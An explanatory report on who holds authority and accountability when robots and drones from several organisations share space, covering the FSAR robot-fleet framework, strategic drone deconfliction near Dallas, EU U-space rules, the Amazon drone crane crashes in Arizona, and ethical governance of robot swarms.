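- Nobody has authority. The carrier blocks the door, and no machine has the right to tell it to back up.
- Authority is in transition. The central system has given up control of the carrier, but the carrier has not yet taken it over, so it waits for an order that will never come.
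- Authority is divergent. The central system and the carrier act on incompatible pictures of the corridor, and each blocks what the other is trying to do.

This is useful because each type needs a different repair. If nobody has authority, the companies have to agree on who gets it. A deadlock during a transition needs a confirmation message and a time limit. Divergence needs a rule about whose picture of the situation counts, and the framework mainly provides that rule. It would not help if all the machines shared a mistake, as they did when the coordination layer accepted the inspector's false report.

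In their simulated experiment, the central system lists a semi-automated transfer point as ready when it isn't, and sends two autonomous vehicles there. Under fixed control, the vehicles deadlock after 12 seconds. In the other version, a vehicle's approach triggers a handoff at 7 seconds, and both transfers finish.

The researchers reproduced the result over the VDA 5050 interface, which suggests that a site could add handoffs without a new message format. But VDA 5050 doesn't guarantee that messages arrive, and the framework assumes that the mediator, the component that manages the handoff, is reliable. If a handoff message got lost, both sides or neither might claim authority, which would cause the kind of deadlock the handoff is meant to prevent.

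The authors acknowledge that they made this assumption, set the thresholds by hand, and tested a single qualitative scenario. The experiment shows that a well-timed handoff can prevent one particular deadlock. It doesn't measure how often such deadlocks occur in a real warehouse, or how often a handoff would give authority to a vehicle with a dirty sensor. The authors also expect the scheme to remain valid as machines become more autonomous, because it depends on the quality of information and not on a shared protocol, which is plausible but can't be established from one scenario.

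### Robots that lend their abilities

Qin's team proposed Federated Single-Agent Robotics (FSAR) in April 2026, partly in response to designs that split a robot's software into several agents, such as one for planning and another for execution. If other robots can deal with these agents separately, an investigator may have to work out which part of a robot agreed to a job. Under FSAR, the rest of the fleet always deals with the robot as one unit, however its software is organized.

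Robots list their abilities in a shared registry, along with whether each ability is available and who may use it. Finding a robot in the registry does not grant permission to use it. When the carrier asks the door robot to open the storeroom, both robots' rules must allow the request, and the door robot then opens the door under its own control. The fleet's software cannot quietly overrule a refusal and must refer the conflict to a person.

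FSAR separates four kinds of authority that a simpler system might combine:

- Authority to request: the carrier may ask for the door to be opened.
- Authority to execute: the door robot may open it.
- Authority to override: a supervisor may stop or change the action.
- Authority to audit: someone may check the record of what happened.

The simulated fleet closely resembles the imagined hospital's, with a delivery robot, a door robot, an inspection robot and a heavy carrier. In the basic door task, the permissions cover requesting, executing and auditing, but not overriding. The delivery robot therefore cannot force the door robot to act, however urgent its package is.

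This is narrower than delegation in some work on software agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Keeping the three apart seems better for the hospital, because the courier firm should answer for a bad request and the door robot's owner should answer if the door closes on somebody's hand.

### Why permission does not pass down a chain

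Authority under FSAR is not transitive. In the simulation, the delivery robot has a trust relationship with the door robot, and the door robot has one with the inspection robot, but the delivery robot cannot give orders to the inspection robot. If authority were transitive, every robot would also have to accept the authority of its partners' partners, and a courier's robot might end up directing a camera in a private ward.

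Setting trust separately for each pair of robots requires more administration, because somebody has to decide how far the two may trust each other. Four robots form six pairs, but 16 form 120. Default settings would reduce the work, but a default that allows too much trust would remove much of the protection.

Software agents raise the same problem when they pass tasks along. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only has to summarise a document and should not inherit permission to change it. The paper reviews proposals that would preserve the whole chain of requests, narrow the permissions at each step, tie them to a task and leave evidence for an audit. It describes this approach as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

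Refusing to pass authority on still leaves a difficult case. Suppose the carrier has no right to have the private ward inspected. It asks the door robot to find out whether the ward is clear, and the door robot, in its own name, asks the inspector. Each request looks legitimate, because the carrier is allowed to contact the door robot and the door robot is allowed to contact the inspector, but the carrier has obtained an inspection it had no right to.

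Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it by what the original requester was entitled to cause, which can be more than the requester may do itself. A carrier that is not allowed to open the storeroom may still be entitled to have it opened for a delivery, so the door robot can properly open it. But the carrier was never entitled to have an inspection carried out in the private ward.

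FSAR checks the rules of both the requesting and the executing robot, and it tracks delegation chains, so an investigator could probably find out afterwards that the carrier started the chain. But if the inspector checks only the door robot's permissions, it will still carry out the inspection. To prevent this, the second request would also have to include the carrier's limits.

### From the robot to a person

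FSAR tries to solve problems as close to the robot as possible. The robot first tries again, then asks another robot for help. If that fails, the fleet's software may give the task to a different machine, and it calls a person only after these options fail. Each level has a limit on time and attempts. In one demonstration, the heavy carrier's gripper deteriorates. The carrier uses up its two attempts, no other robot can help, the task cannot be reassigned, and the problem reaches the fleet supervisor.

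A task can be reassigned only at a point from which another robot can continue. A robot can easily take over a package left on a shelf, but not one halfway through a closing door. A robot that offers help after a failure gains no new permissions. This stops it from getting into a secured room by declaring an emergency, but somebody may have to grant a permission at night.

If the first three levels took 30 seconds each, the hospital's supervisor would hear about the stuck door after a minute and a half instead of four hours. But the process starts only when a robot registers a failure. Two robots waiting for each other may both be working normally, so someone has to decide how long a robot may wait before the wait counts as a failure.

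The levels also help less in an event like the San Francisco blackout, because every robot's neighbours would have the same problem and the requests would still reach the supervisor at the same time. Qin's team did not test this kind of failure.

### What the FSAR simulation compared

The researchers ran the evaluation in simulation, without physical robots. They modeled messages, decisions and breakdowns, but left out sensor noise and the physics of movement. Messages arrived up to half a second late, but none were lost.

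The five scenarios were a delivery through a secured door, a joint delivery of a heavy load, a failing gripper, an inspection with restricted permissions, and several tasks competing for the same robots. The team compared FSAR with a central controller that made all the decisions, and with a fleet in which each robot consisted of four separate agents. It ran each scenario 20 times per design, for 300 runs in total.

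| Average result | FSAR | Central controller | Robots divided into agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Governance locality | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Recovery containment | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Authority conflicts per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Time to reassign a task or escalate | 3.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Runs that needed the fleet supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |

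Governance locality is the share of decisions for which the one robot or supervisor responsible is named directly in the record. Recovery containment is the share of failures that the robot resolves alone or with another robot's help.

The abstract highlights two effect sizes, d = 2.91 for governance locality against the central controller and d = 4.88 for recovery containment against the divided robots. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the paper's table of statistical tests gives 4.88 for governance locality, and it gives 0.48 for recovery containment against the divided robots.

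The smaller number is much more plausible. The two containment scores differ by 0.09, so a d of 4.88 would require a spread of only about 0.02. The paper reports a margin of error of 0.03 over 100 runs, which implies a spread of about 0.15. The abstract therefore seems to give the wrong number for recovery, making a moderate effect look very large.

### How far the metrics favour FSAR

The governance locality score mostly reflects how the researchers defined the measure. In their example of ten decisions, FSAR scores 9 out of 10 and the central design scores 3. The other seven decisions are recorded as the controller's, and the researchers don't count the controller as the party really responsible. If they did, the central design would score 10, higher than FSAR.

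They have a reasonable argument for excluding it. A log entry that records only the coordinator assigning a job to a robot omits which robot asked for help and whether the assigned robot was fit to provide it. But a programmer could add these details to a central log without redesigning the fleet. The result gives little reason to abandon the view that a central planner makes records easier to find.

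The central controller also seems to be a weak baseline. In the scenario with competing tasks, it gave the door robot two jobs at once and caused an authority conflict in 85% of runs. A controller that monitors the whole fleet should be able to track which robots it has already assigned.

Recovery containment is hard to trust because it improved when the researchers removed its main mechanism, layered recovery, from FSAR. It rose from 0.90 to 0.97, although the share of completed tasks fell from 95% to 74%. They explain that failures then went straight to a human, but under their own definition that should have lowered containment. The measure may also rest on too little data, because the team injected gripper or motor faults with a probability of 30% in two of the five scenarios, which would mean about 12 faulty runs among the 100 for each design.

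Qin's team acknowledges much of this. The paper calls the large effect sizes "structural artifacts" of the designs and says that FSAR's architecture guarantees governance locality. It names the home-made comparison systems as the evaluation's most important limitation, and the team has published its code so that others can test better ones.

The team's related work does not fill the gap. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for whether robots stay within their permissions and leave usable records, but the team did not test fleets with it. The paper lists FSAR as still under review. Earlier reviewers had worried that this benchmark, too, favoured the team's kind of design, so the team added systems modelled on other people's work. All four systems then scored almost perfectly on recovery, including one that retried blindly, and the team concluded that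 its recovery scenarios were too easy.

FSAR also relies on each robot to enforce its own rules. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated this for single robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* and report that their software caught 61.3% of violations that arose during a task. But they had set the detectors' average sensitivity to about 60%, so the result largely reflects that setting. The detection rate on real robots remains unknown, and a fleet that leaves decisions to its robots depends heavily on it.

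Some of the FSAR results are still informative, because completed tasks are easy to count. With four robots, FSAR did about as well as the central controller but took somewhat longer to reassign work. With 16 robots, it completed 88% of tasks against the controller's 81%, although a better controller might close that gap. Removing the shared registry cut completed deliveries through the door from 95% to 20%, because the delivery robot could no longer find a partner. Robots that can work independently may therefore still depend on one shared service for any task that needs two of them.

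### Moving authority or leaving it with the robot

FSAR might have avoided the deadlock at the transfer point without a handoff. A vehicle that detected that the point was not ready could have refused the job under its own rules, and the central system could not have forced it. FSAR does less well when the robot has bad information. If a vehicle with a dirty sensor refuses to enter an empty corridor, the refusal stands until a person deals with it. The framework of Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff could in principle give the decision to a central system with better information.

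Moving authority between machines makes an investigation harder, however. If a handoff happens at 7.0 seconds and a collision at 7.2, an investigator needs clocks that agree to within a fraction of a second to tell which machine had authority. The investigator also needs to know what each model contained and why the mediator chose one over another. FSAR's record is simpler because the robot that acts always has the authority to execute.

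That simplicity is lost when two robots carry one object. If the load starts to tip, both have to adjust their grip within milliseconds, and each one's movement limits what the other can do. Qin's team concedes that this strains the rule that each robot controls its own execution, and that neither robot could try to recover alone before involving the other. They suggest giving the two robots a separate fast connection and recording the task under both. If the load fell on someone, both robots' records would be relevant, but neither would show how much each robot had contributed to the accident.

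The team also accepts that a single commander may be better in a rescue operation or a war, where the checks could take too long. An operator could loosen FSAR's rules to imitate central control, but this would remove most of the reasons for using it. For a hospital, a combination seems sensible. The freshness of information would determine whose report a robot should rely on, while the same robot would act throughout.

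### Whether a person answers

The word "responsibility" in the July framework's name means decision authority. Only a control system and pieces of equipment can hold that authority, and a vehicle that takes over at 7 seconds cannot explain its actions to an injured worker or pay her. The framework could produce a good record of which machine was in charge, but the site would need a separate rule linking each machine to a company.

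FSAR comes closer, because it gives each robot a local supervisor and adds one for the fleet. When two robots wanted the delivery robot at the same time, the simulated fleet supervisor gave priority to the more urgent job. But these supervisors are only roles in a diagram, and the power to intervene does not make them accountable. The evaluation also treats fewer calls to the supervisor as an improvement, which is right only if the robots do well on the cases they don't refer. Qin and colleagues say their benchmark measures how a system behaves and cannot show whether the organisation running it has responsible procedures.

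FSAR federates robots, although the name "federated" might also suggest several companies. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report on software agents prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those in which several organisations follow agreed rules and none can control the whole system alone. A fleet with one supervisor at the top fits the single-organisation case more naturally. The hospital has four organisations, and FSAR does not specify which of them employs the fleet supervisor or whether the other three must obey her.

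*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) directly addresses the missing link to a person. It proposes digital credentials that bind each software agent to a human owner, and it keeps this ownership separate from temporary permissions. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period, and she remains the accountable owner after the permission expires.

In the hospital, the record of a door request would link the door robot to its owner, even after the delivery was over. For a company's robot, the credential should probably name both the company and an officer with the power to withdraw the robot or change its rules. If it named only the night supervisor, it would be easy to find someone to question, but she might have had no say in how the robots were set up.

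## Drones of competing companies in shared airspace

While the two 2026 proposals are still research, rival delivery companies near Dallas, Texas, already fly their drones through the same airspace. No company has authority over another's drones. Each company shares its flight plans before take-off and has to plan around those already in place. The companies run this system with oversight from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

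### Shared flights near Dallas

Drone pilots in the United States normally have to keep their aircraft in sight. A company that delivers across several suburbs needs an exemption from this rule. If two companies have exemptions for the same area, their drones could collide. Air traffic controllers don't separate small drones at low altitudes. Pilots can warn one another by filing written notices, but according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, these notices are poorly suited to frequent automated flights close together.

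In 2023, drone companies asked the FAA to help them start using an automated traffic management system, and the work began in North Texas. In July 2024, the FAA approved the planning services of Zipline and of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, and in October it approved those of DroneUp and ANRA Technologies. The main dates come from *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the United States submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

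The drone delivery companies Wing and Flytrex began sharing airspace in May 2025, according to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026). Wing describes the arrangement as the first in the country in which two commercial delivery services shared airspace this way in daily operations. By January 2026, Flytrex counted 17 service providers and operators in the national programme.

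Flytrex also says the two companies made about 8,000 delivery flights in overlapping airspace around the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex reports no airspace conflicts.

This is encouraging, but the figure is the company's own, and "conflict" in this field usually means that two flight plans overlap. The figure may therefore mean only that the software never approved overlapping plans. McNabb's article gives no count of near misses or of plans that had to change. Even if no drones came dangerously close, 8,000 flights are too few to establish that such encounters are very rare. If one happened every 2,700 flights on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 8,000. At that rate, two companies that make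 thousands of flights a month would have roughly one or two such encounters a month.

### How two flight plans stay apart

Strategic deconfliction means adjusting flight plans in advance so that they don't overlap. The Dallas companies follow ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each operator uses a service provider, which may be another company or its own software. The process works as follows:

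1. The provider turns the planned route into one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The blocks include a margin for wind, navigation errors and late departures.
2. The provider asks a shared discovery service which other providers have plans nearby. This service works like an index. It holds the approximate location of each plan and the contact details of its provider, but not the details of the flight.
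3. The provider gets the nearby plans from the other providers and checks for conflicts. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If the rules don't allow the overlap, the later plan has to change. The standard doesn't prescribe how, so the drone might leave later, fly higher or take another route.
5. The provider registers its plan and includes the current version number of every nearby plan, to show that it has up-to-date information. If one of those plans has changed in the meantime, the discovery service refuses the registration and the provider has to check again.
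6. During the flight, the provider watches for departures from the plan. If the drone leaves its blocks or stops reporting its position for too long, the provider marks the flight as "nonconforming", adds blocks for where the drone might go, and notifies the other providers concerned. A drone that doesn't return to its plan in time becomes "contingent", and that flight can't go back to normal status.

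Suppose a grocery drone and a pharmacy drone both have to cross the same car park at the same height. Each needs 20 seconds to cross, and each provider adds a margin of 50 seconds before and after.

| | Expected crossing | Reserved time |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery drone, planned first | 10:04:50 to 10:05:10 | 10:04:00 to 10:06:00 |
| Pharmacy drone, planned second | 10:05:50 to 10:06:10 | 10:05:00 to 10:07:00 |

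If both drones are on time, the grocery drone leaves the area 40 seconds before the pharmacy drone arrives. Their reservations overlap for a minute, so the plans conflict. The pharmacy drone can take off just over a minute later, or cross above the grocery drone's block. Under Open-RMF, negotiation might have led the grocery drone to give way if that reduced the total delay, but the drone standard doesn't include negotiation.

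Suppose that a gust pushes the grocery drone out of its block at 10:05, and its provider reserves the airspace around the car park until 10:08. The pharmacy drone's provider receives a warning, but nobody orders the drone to turn back. Although the pharmacy drone has followed its plan, its operator has to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether to wait, change course or rely on the drone's own sensors.

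### Who goes first

ASTM leaves priority levels to regulators. A lower-priority flight has to plan around a higher-priority one, and if two flights have the same priority and may not overlap, the one planned first keeps its place. A regulator could give medical flights their own level, but the September 2025 paper to ICAO still lists prioritisation among the capabilities that the FAA wanted to add. In Texas at that time, a drone carrying urgent medicine might therefore have had to plan around a food delivery that was planned earlier.

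In practice, "planned first" means accepted first. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated two providers that had to replan 40 flights at nearly the same time, for example because part of the airspace had been closed for an important visitor. One operator might submit its plan first, but the other operator's provider might finish checking for conflicts sooner and register its plan. The slower provider then has to start again because the registered plans have changed.

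In the simulation, the system always rejected one particular flight under normal conditions. When Jessen slowed the rival provider's connection to the discovery service, that flight became more likely to be accepted. A company could therefore gain better access to the airspace by moving its servers closer to the discovery service, even if its deliveries were no more urgent than anyone else's.

Companies could also reserve more time than they need. If the grocery drone's provider used margins of five minutes instead of 50 seconds, it would reserve the car park from 9:59:50 to 10:10:10, and the pharmacy drone would have to leave more than five minutes late. Under the standard, reservations are meant to be as small as safety allows, and providers have to monitor how well each operator keeps to its plans over time. But this monitoring mainly catches reservations that are too small, because an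 operator with oversized reservations would stay inside them more often and get a better score.

The FAA says on its website that the industry's framework "assures equitable access to shared airspace". That seems too strong, since ASTM explicitly sets no requirements for fairness. Providers only have to keep logs that could be used later to help write such requirements.

### What planning cannot prevent

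*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes planning as one of three layers of protection. A second layer has to separate drones that come too close during a flight, and the last resort is an onboard collision-avoidance system. ASTM's standard covers neither of these layers, nor does it cover drones outside the system. It deals with crewed aircraft only if someone has reserved airspace for them.

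ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction reduces the probability of midair collisions by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The reduction depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they depart from their plans. If 80% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both are participants in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of encounters. Perfect planning could then prevent at most 64% of collisions, a reduction by a factor of less than three. A reduction by a factor of 100 would require about 99.5% of drones to take part.

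Planning also slows down when many companies need it at once. In Jessen's simulation, a drone already in the air strayed from its plan just as the 40 other flights were replanning. It had 60 seconds to get a new plan or declare an emergency procedure. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the conflict check alone took up to nearly 30 seconds for most flights. The operator still had to calculate a route, approve it and send it to the drone before the 60 seconds ran out.

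The simulated providers simply tried again after each failure, so more sophisticated software might do much better. Jessen suggests some form of priority for drones that need to replan in flight. The problem resembles the robotaxi backlog in San Francisco, but a drone usually has less time because it can't wait in the air for long.

### Duties under American rules

The arrangement in Dallas relies on exemptions for individual operators. The FAA reviews a provider's service and issues a letter of acceptance, but emphasises that this is not certification. An operator that uses the service gets "safety credit" when applying for an exemption. The operator remains responsible for its flights and needs a separate way to avoid crewed aircraft, such as human observers or a detection system.

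On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal to replace these exemptions with general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would apply to operators, and Part 146 to companies that provide services such as strategic deconfliction, whom the FAA calls automated data service providers. The main duties would change roughly as follows.

| | Current arrangement | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
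| Operator | Applies for an exemption and answers for its own flights | Needs FAA authorisation under Part 108 and has to meet its safety and operating standards |
| Data service provider | Obtains a letter of acceptance and follows an agreement among providers | Needs a certificate under Part 146 |
| FAA | Reviews each service and observes the industry's committees | Certifies providers, authorises operators and enforces the rules |

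Certification would probably make a provider easier to hold accountable, because its duties to the FAA would no longer depend on a temporary programme. But the proposal hadn't yet become law in early December 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December for the final rule, and a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

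The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule for drones and crewed aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would generally have the right of way over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The exceptions include busy airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing at an airport. Outside these exceptions, a private pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to a small drone that she might not see in time. This would shift part of the duty to avoid a collision from a delivery company to a pilot who has no part in its business.

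AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments addressed right of way. The FAA took further comments on the subject in early 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid each other.

### U-space in the European Union

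The European Union's U-space Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023. It lets member states designate areas as U-space airspace, where drone operators must use certified service providers. A common information service gives all the providers the same official data, such as the area's boundaries and any temporary restrictions.

Under the European rules, a provider's flight authorisation service settles conflicts when it approves a flight plan, usually before take-off, as *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes. Special operations such as police and rescue flights have priority, and otherwise the first request wins. A drone carrying medicine therefore has priority over one carrying a burrito only if the medical flight counts as a special operation.

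The clearest difference is that European providers have their duties by law, while American providers have accepted many of the same duties by signing an agreement with their competitors. A European authority should therefore find it easier to act against a provider that shares poor data. However, companies have had less chance to test the European rules in daily business. Autonomy Global's *The Global State of UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* describes frustration in Europe at the slow pace of commercial operations compared with North America. In 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was reviewing the guidance on applying the regulation, according to Unmanned Airspace.

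### Two drones and one crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the board's factual report on the first drone, and Adam Report (2025) reprints its account of both. The sequence was:

- At 5:30 am, a mobile crane arrived at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's launch area.
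- At about 6:58, Amazon's ground crew scanned the surrounding area from a rooftop and found no obstructions.
- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers erected the crane.
- At 9:47:24, the first drone departed.
- At 9:49:03, its flight data ended about 150 feet from the crane.
- At 9:56:25, the second drone departed.
- At 9:58:08, Amazon lost contact with it.

The NTSB reported no injuries. Its factual report on the first drone doesn't give a probable cause, but the timing of the scans is an obvious weakness. Amazon's crews normally scanned once in the morning and again around midday, so a crane that went up after the first scan could stand unnoticed for hours. The planned flight altitude was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane was 197.3 feet high. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared it by less than three feet. The crane operator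 thought they had struck it lower, at 150 to 165 feet.

The second drone departed nearly seven and a half minutes after the first drone's data ended. The first crash could therefore have served as a warning, provided that Amazon noticed it promptly and had a rule to hold other flights on that route. The NTSB's report on the first drone doesn't establish when Amazon's staff learned of the crash. Holding flights after an unexplained loss would sometimes delay deliveries unnecessarily, but a few late parcels matter less than keeping a second drone and its battery from falling on a building site.

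The crane operator knew about the first impact immediately, and he had stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone hit. He could probably have prevented the second flight if he had had a number to call and someone at Amazon had answered within 30 seconds, as California requires of robotaxi companies.

Shared flight planning might not have helped much. The two drones were never close to colliding with each other, so a check for overlapping plans would have found nothing wrong. Under ASTM's standard, a provider that stopped receiving the first drone's position would eventually have marked the flight as nonconforming, and other flights would have had to plan around the area where the drone might be. But less than three weeks before the accident, the US paper to ICAO listed this kind of warning as a future service. The paper also didn't include Arizona among the states where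 it said providers had deployed their services.

Even a complete system would have given an imperfect warning. The extra blocks show where a lost drone might be, but not what brought it down. Once the operator closes the flight, the provider has to delete the plan, and other providers no longer receive its details. The warning could therefore disappear while the crane was still standing. An authorised organisation can instead publish a constraint, which marks an area and a period of time, but somebody first has to find out about the crane and report it.

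Both drones belonged to Amazon, so it was at least clear who had to answer for them. If the second had belonged to Wing, Amazon would have needed to tell a competitor about its own crash within minutes, before it knew the cause. A lawyer might well advise against that, so the FAA or the agreement among providers would probably have to require companies to share unexplained losses.

Amazon planned to resume deliveries on 3 October, two days after the accident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Particle News' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that the company's internal review found no fault in its system, and that Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions. These inspections address the most obvious problem, but the old schedule of scans should also count as part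 of Amazon's system, so the finding of "no fault" seems to cover only the machines.

### Private companies as traffic managers

Critics can reasonably object that keeping aircraft apart is a public function that private companies shouldn't run for themselves. The FAA says that under the Dallas arrangement "the industry manages the airspace" with FAA oversight. Representatives of the service providers sit on the committees that govern data sharing and technical standards, while the FAA and NASA send only observers. Shai Karassikov, who co-chairs the technical committee, is also a product manager at Flytrex, one of the companies the rules affect.

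The companies' best reply is that they run the system but don't approve themselves. The FAA reviews every service, and each provider has to pass automated tests. An FAA briefing also lists a potential service that would give the agency access to providers' historical data, which would help it investigate accidents and complaints about unfair access. The reply answers the objection reasonably well on safety, but less well on fairness, where the FAA has no detailed standard to enforce.

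Industry has also been reluctant to make these services compulsory. According to another FAA paper for ICAO, many members of an advisory committee in 2022 wanted the agency to certify traffic services eventually, but didn't want every operator to have to use particular ones. Letting operators choose is sensible in remote places with hardly any drones, but over a busy suburb it would undermine the main benefit, because each company's protection depends on other companies nearby taking part.

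The system also depends on honest data. The InterUSS project develops software for the discovery service, and its manager, Chris Clark, told CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, that trust is essential. The version numbers help, and an automated test published by InterUSS confirms that the discovery service rejects an overlapping plan if the provider hasn't included the other plan's number. But to protect the privacy of companies and their customers, the discovery service doesn't hold flight details, so it can check that a provider has the latest version of a rival's plan but not that the provider has avoided it. The rival would have to notice the overlap itself when it received the new plan.

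Small operators may find it expensive to get a service of their own accepted. A provider has to supply, among other things, a service description, a matrix of requirements and a passing test report, and it needs an operator as a partner. A small company can avoid most of this work by hiring an existing provider, and Unmanned Airspace reports that an industry task force has published a template contract that sets out who is responsible for what. But the company would still depend on a supplier that might be its largest competitor or also serve that competitor.

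The Department of Transportation is at least aware of the risk. Its chief of staff, Pete Meachum, says in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the secretary "doesn't want lock-in protection for incumbents", though he was mainly explaining why the final rule had taken so long and why it shouldn't tie companies to today's technology. Small operators would also benefit from a limit on oversized airspace reservations and a rule that no operator gets to fly first because of a faster connection.

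## Robot swarms without a central controller

Each delivery drone near Dallas has a flight plan, so an investigator can compare what it did with what its operator intended. A robot in a swarm usually has no plan for the group. It reacts to its surroundings and to nearby robots, and these reactions together produce what roboticists call emergent behaviour. Because no robot's program describes this behaviour, it is hard to predict before an accident or attribute to anyone afterwards.

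### How local rules produce a ring of robots

Each robot in *SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) has one distance sensor, which detects whether another robot is in its line of sight. Its program consists of four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when it detects a robot, and another pair for when it doesn't. Depending on these numbers, eight identical robots gather in a cluster, chase one another in a circle or spread out.

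An invented set of rules shows how the circle can form. Every robot drives forward at the same speed, turning left when there is no robot straight ahead and right when there is one.

1. A robot on its own never detects anything, so it keeps turning left and drives in a small circle.
2. When its sensor sweeps onto another robot, it turns right until it loses that robot, then left until it finds it again. The sensor therefore stays on the other robot's right-hand edge.
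3. If each robot follows the next in this way, the last can end up following the first, and the group drives anticlockwise in a ring.

Suppose N disc-shaped robots of radius r form an evenly spaced ring of radius R. Each sensor points along the tangent of the ring, and it just touches the next robot if

R = r/(1 − cos(360°/N))

With r = 5 cm, eight robots form a ring about 44 cm across, including their bodies, and sixteen form one about 1.4 metres across. In a hospital corridor two metres wide, a bed could get past the first ring but not the second.

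Each robot's program specifies only when to turn left and right, so an engineer reading it wouldn't find the ring. A test with eight robots wouldn't reveal that 16 block the corridor. Whoever decides how many robots to release is therefore making a design decision, perhaps without realising it. Real swarms are also less predictable than this one. Wheels slip, sensors misread and chance affects which robots meet, so the same swarm may behave differently from one day to the next.

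### Asking what could go wrong

Swarm designers rely on emergent behaviour, which engineers normally treat as a bug and try to remove. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, give this as the main reason existing frameworks for responsible robotics are not enough for swarms. They knew of no commercial swarm in real-world use at the time, so they could propose a procedure before the first accidents.

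At its centre is ethical risk assessment, a method from the British standard BS 8611. It extends ordinary risk assessment beyond physical injury to harms such as lost privacy, lost jobs and pollution. For a swarm, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The designers present their idea to the people it affects, along with officials, lawyers and environmental groups. This group can reject it.
2. A mixed team of designers and stakeholders asks what could go wrong, both with a single robot and with the swarm as a whole. It rates each risk as high, medium or low and proposes a way to reduce it.
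3. After tests in simulation and with real robots, the stakeholders and designers check whether the design includes these measures and whether it has created new risks.

The team can start from the ten questions in Hunt and Hauert's *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (2020). One is whether there is a way to analyse the swarm's failures, and another is whether an attacker could subvert its emergent behaviour. Winfield and colleagues count only three of the ten as questions about individual robots. An inspector who examined each robot separately would mostly answer those three.

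The paper applies the method to four imaginary swarms.

| Swarm | A hazard of the group | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Courier robots that neighbourhoods own | They gather on a road or at a hospital entrance | Control rules that prevent clustering |
| Thirty large firefighting drones over California | They put out a controlled burn or a barbecue without consent | Firefighters approve each attack, or people mark safe fires in an app |
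| Hundreds of floating pollution sensors | They drift together into "robot-bergs" | Control rules that keep them apart |
| Trillions of medical nanorobots that attack cancer cells | They cause harm together that one alone could not | Clinical trials and a "stop and clear" signal |

The examples are useful because several of the hazards would be easy to miss. For instance, it is fine for one courier robot to stop behind another, but forty doing so at a hospital entrance could delay an ambulance. The ratings are less useful because they estimate only how likely a harm is, so a nuisance and an equally likely disaster would get the same rating. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the assessment is subjective and may miss risks. Since all four swarms are fictional, there is no evidence yet that the method catches more than a good safety review would.

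The firefighting drones would need a separate assessment before anyone used them for war, and that assessment would be much harder to pass. In *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) notes widespread scepticism that military swarms can be compatible with humanitarian law and human accountability.

### A board and its records

Winfield and colleagues propose that a governance board oversee a swarm once it is running, with the power to order changes. The board would include stakeholder representatives, the head of the operations team and at least one independent expert, and an independent expert would chair it. It would monitor the swarm closely during a probationary period, relax its oversight if little went wrong, and tighten it again after a serious accident.

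The operators would record each robot's battery level, sensor readings, motor commands and behaviour, the swarm's overall arrangement, and every human intervention. The board would have direct access to these logs. After an accident, an independent team would use the logs and witness accounts to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

The second question may be the hardest, because a complete log of the blocked corridor would show 16 robots following their rules. To find the cause, an investigator would probably have to rerun the swarm in simulation with different numbers of robots. Winfield and colleagues know of no research on investigating swarm accidents and suggest starting from similar work on social robots.

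With the board in place, it is fairly clear who can change the swarm's priorities, but less clear who is accountable for the board's decisions. If the board ended the probationary period too early and somebody got hurt, it would appoint the team investigating its own decision. According to the paper, the regulator would be expected to start the investigation in regulated fields. That would largely avoid this conflict of interest.

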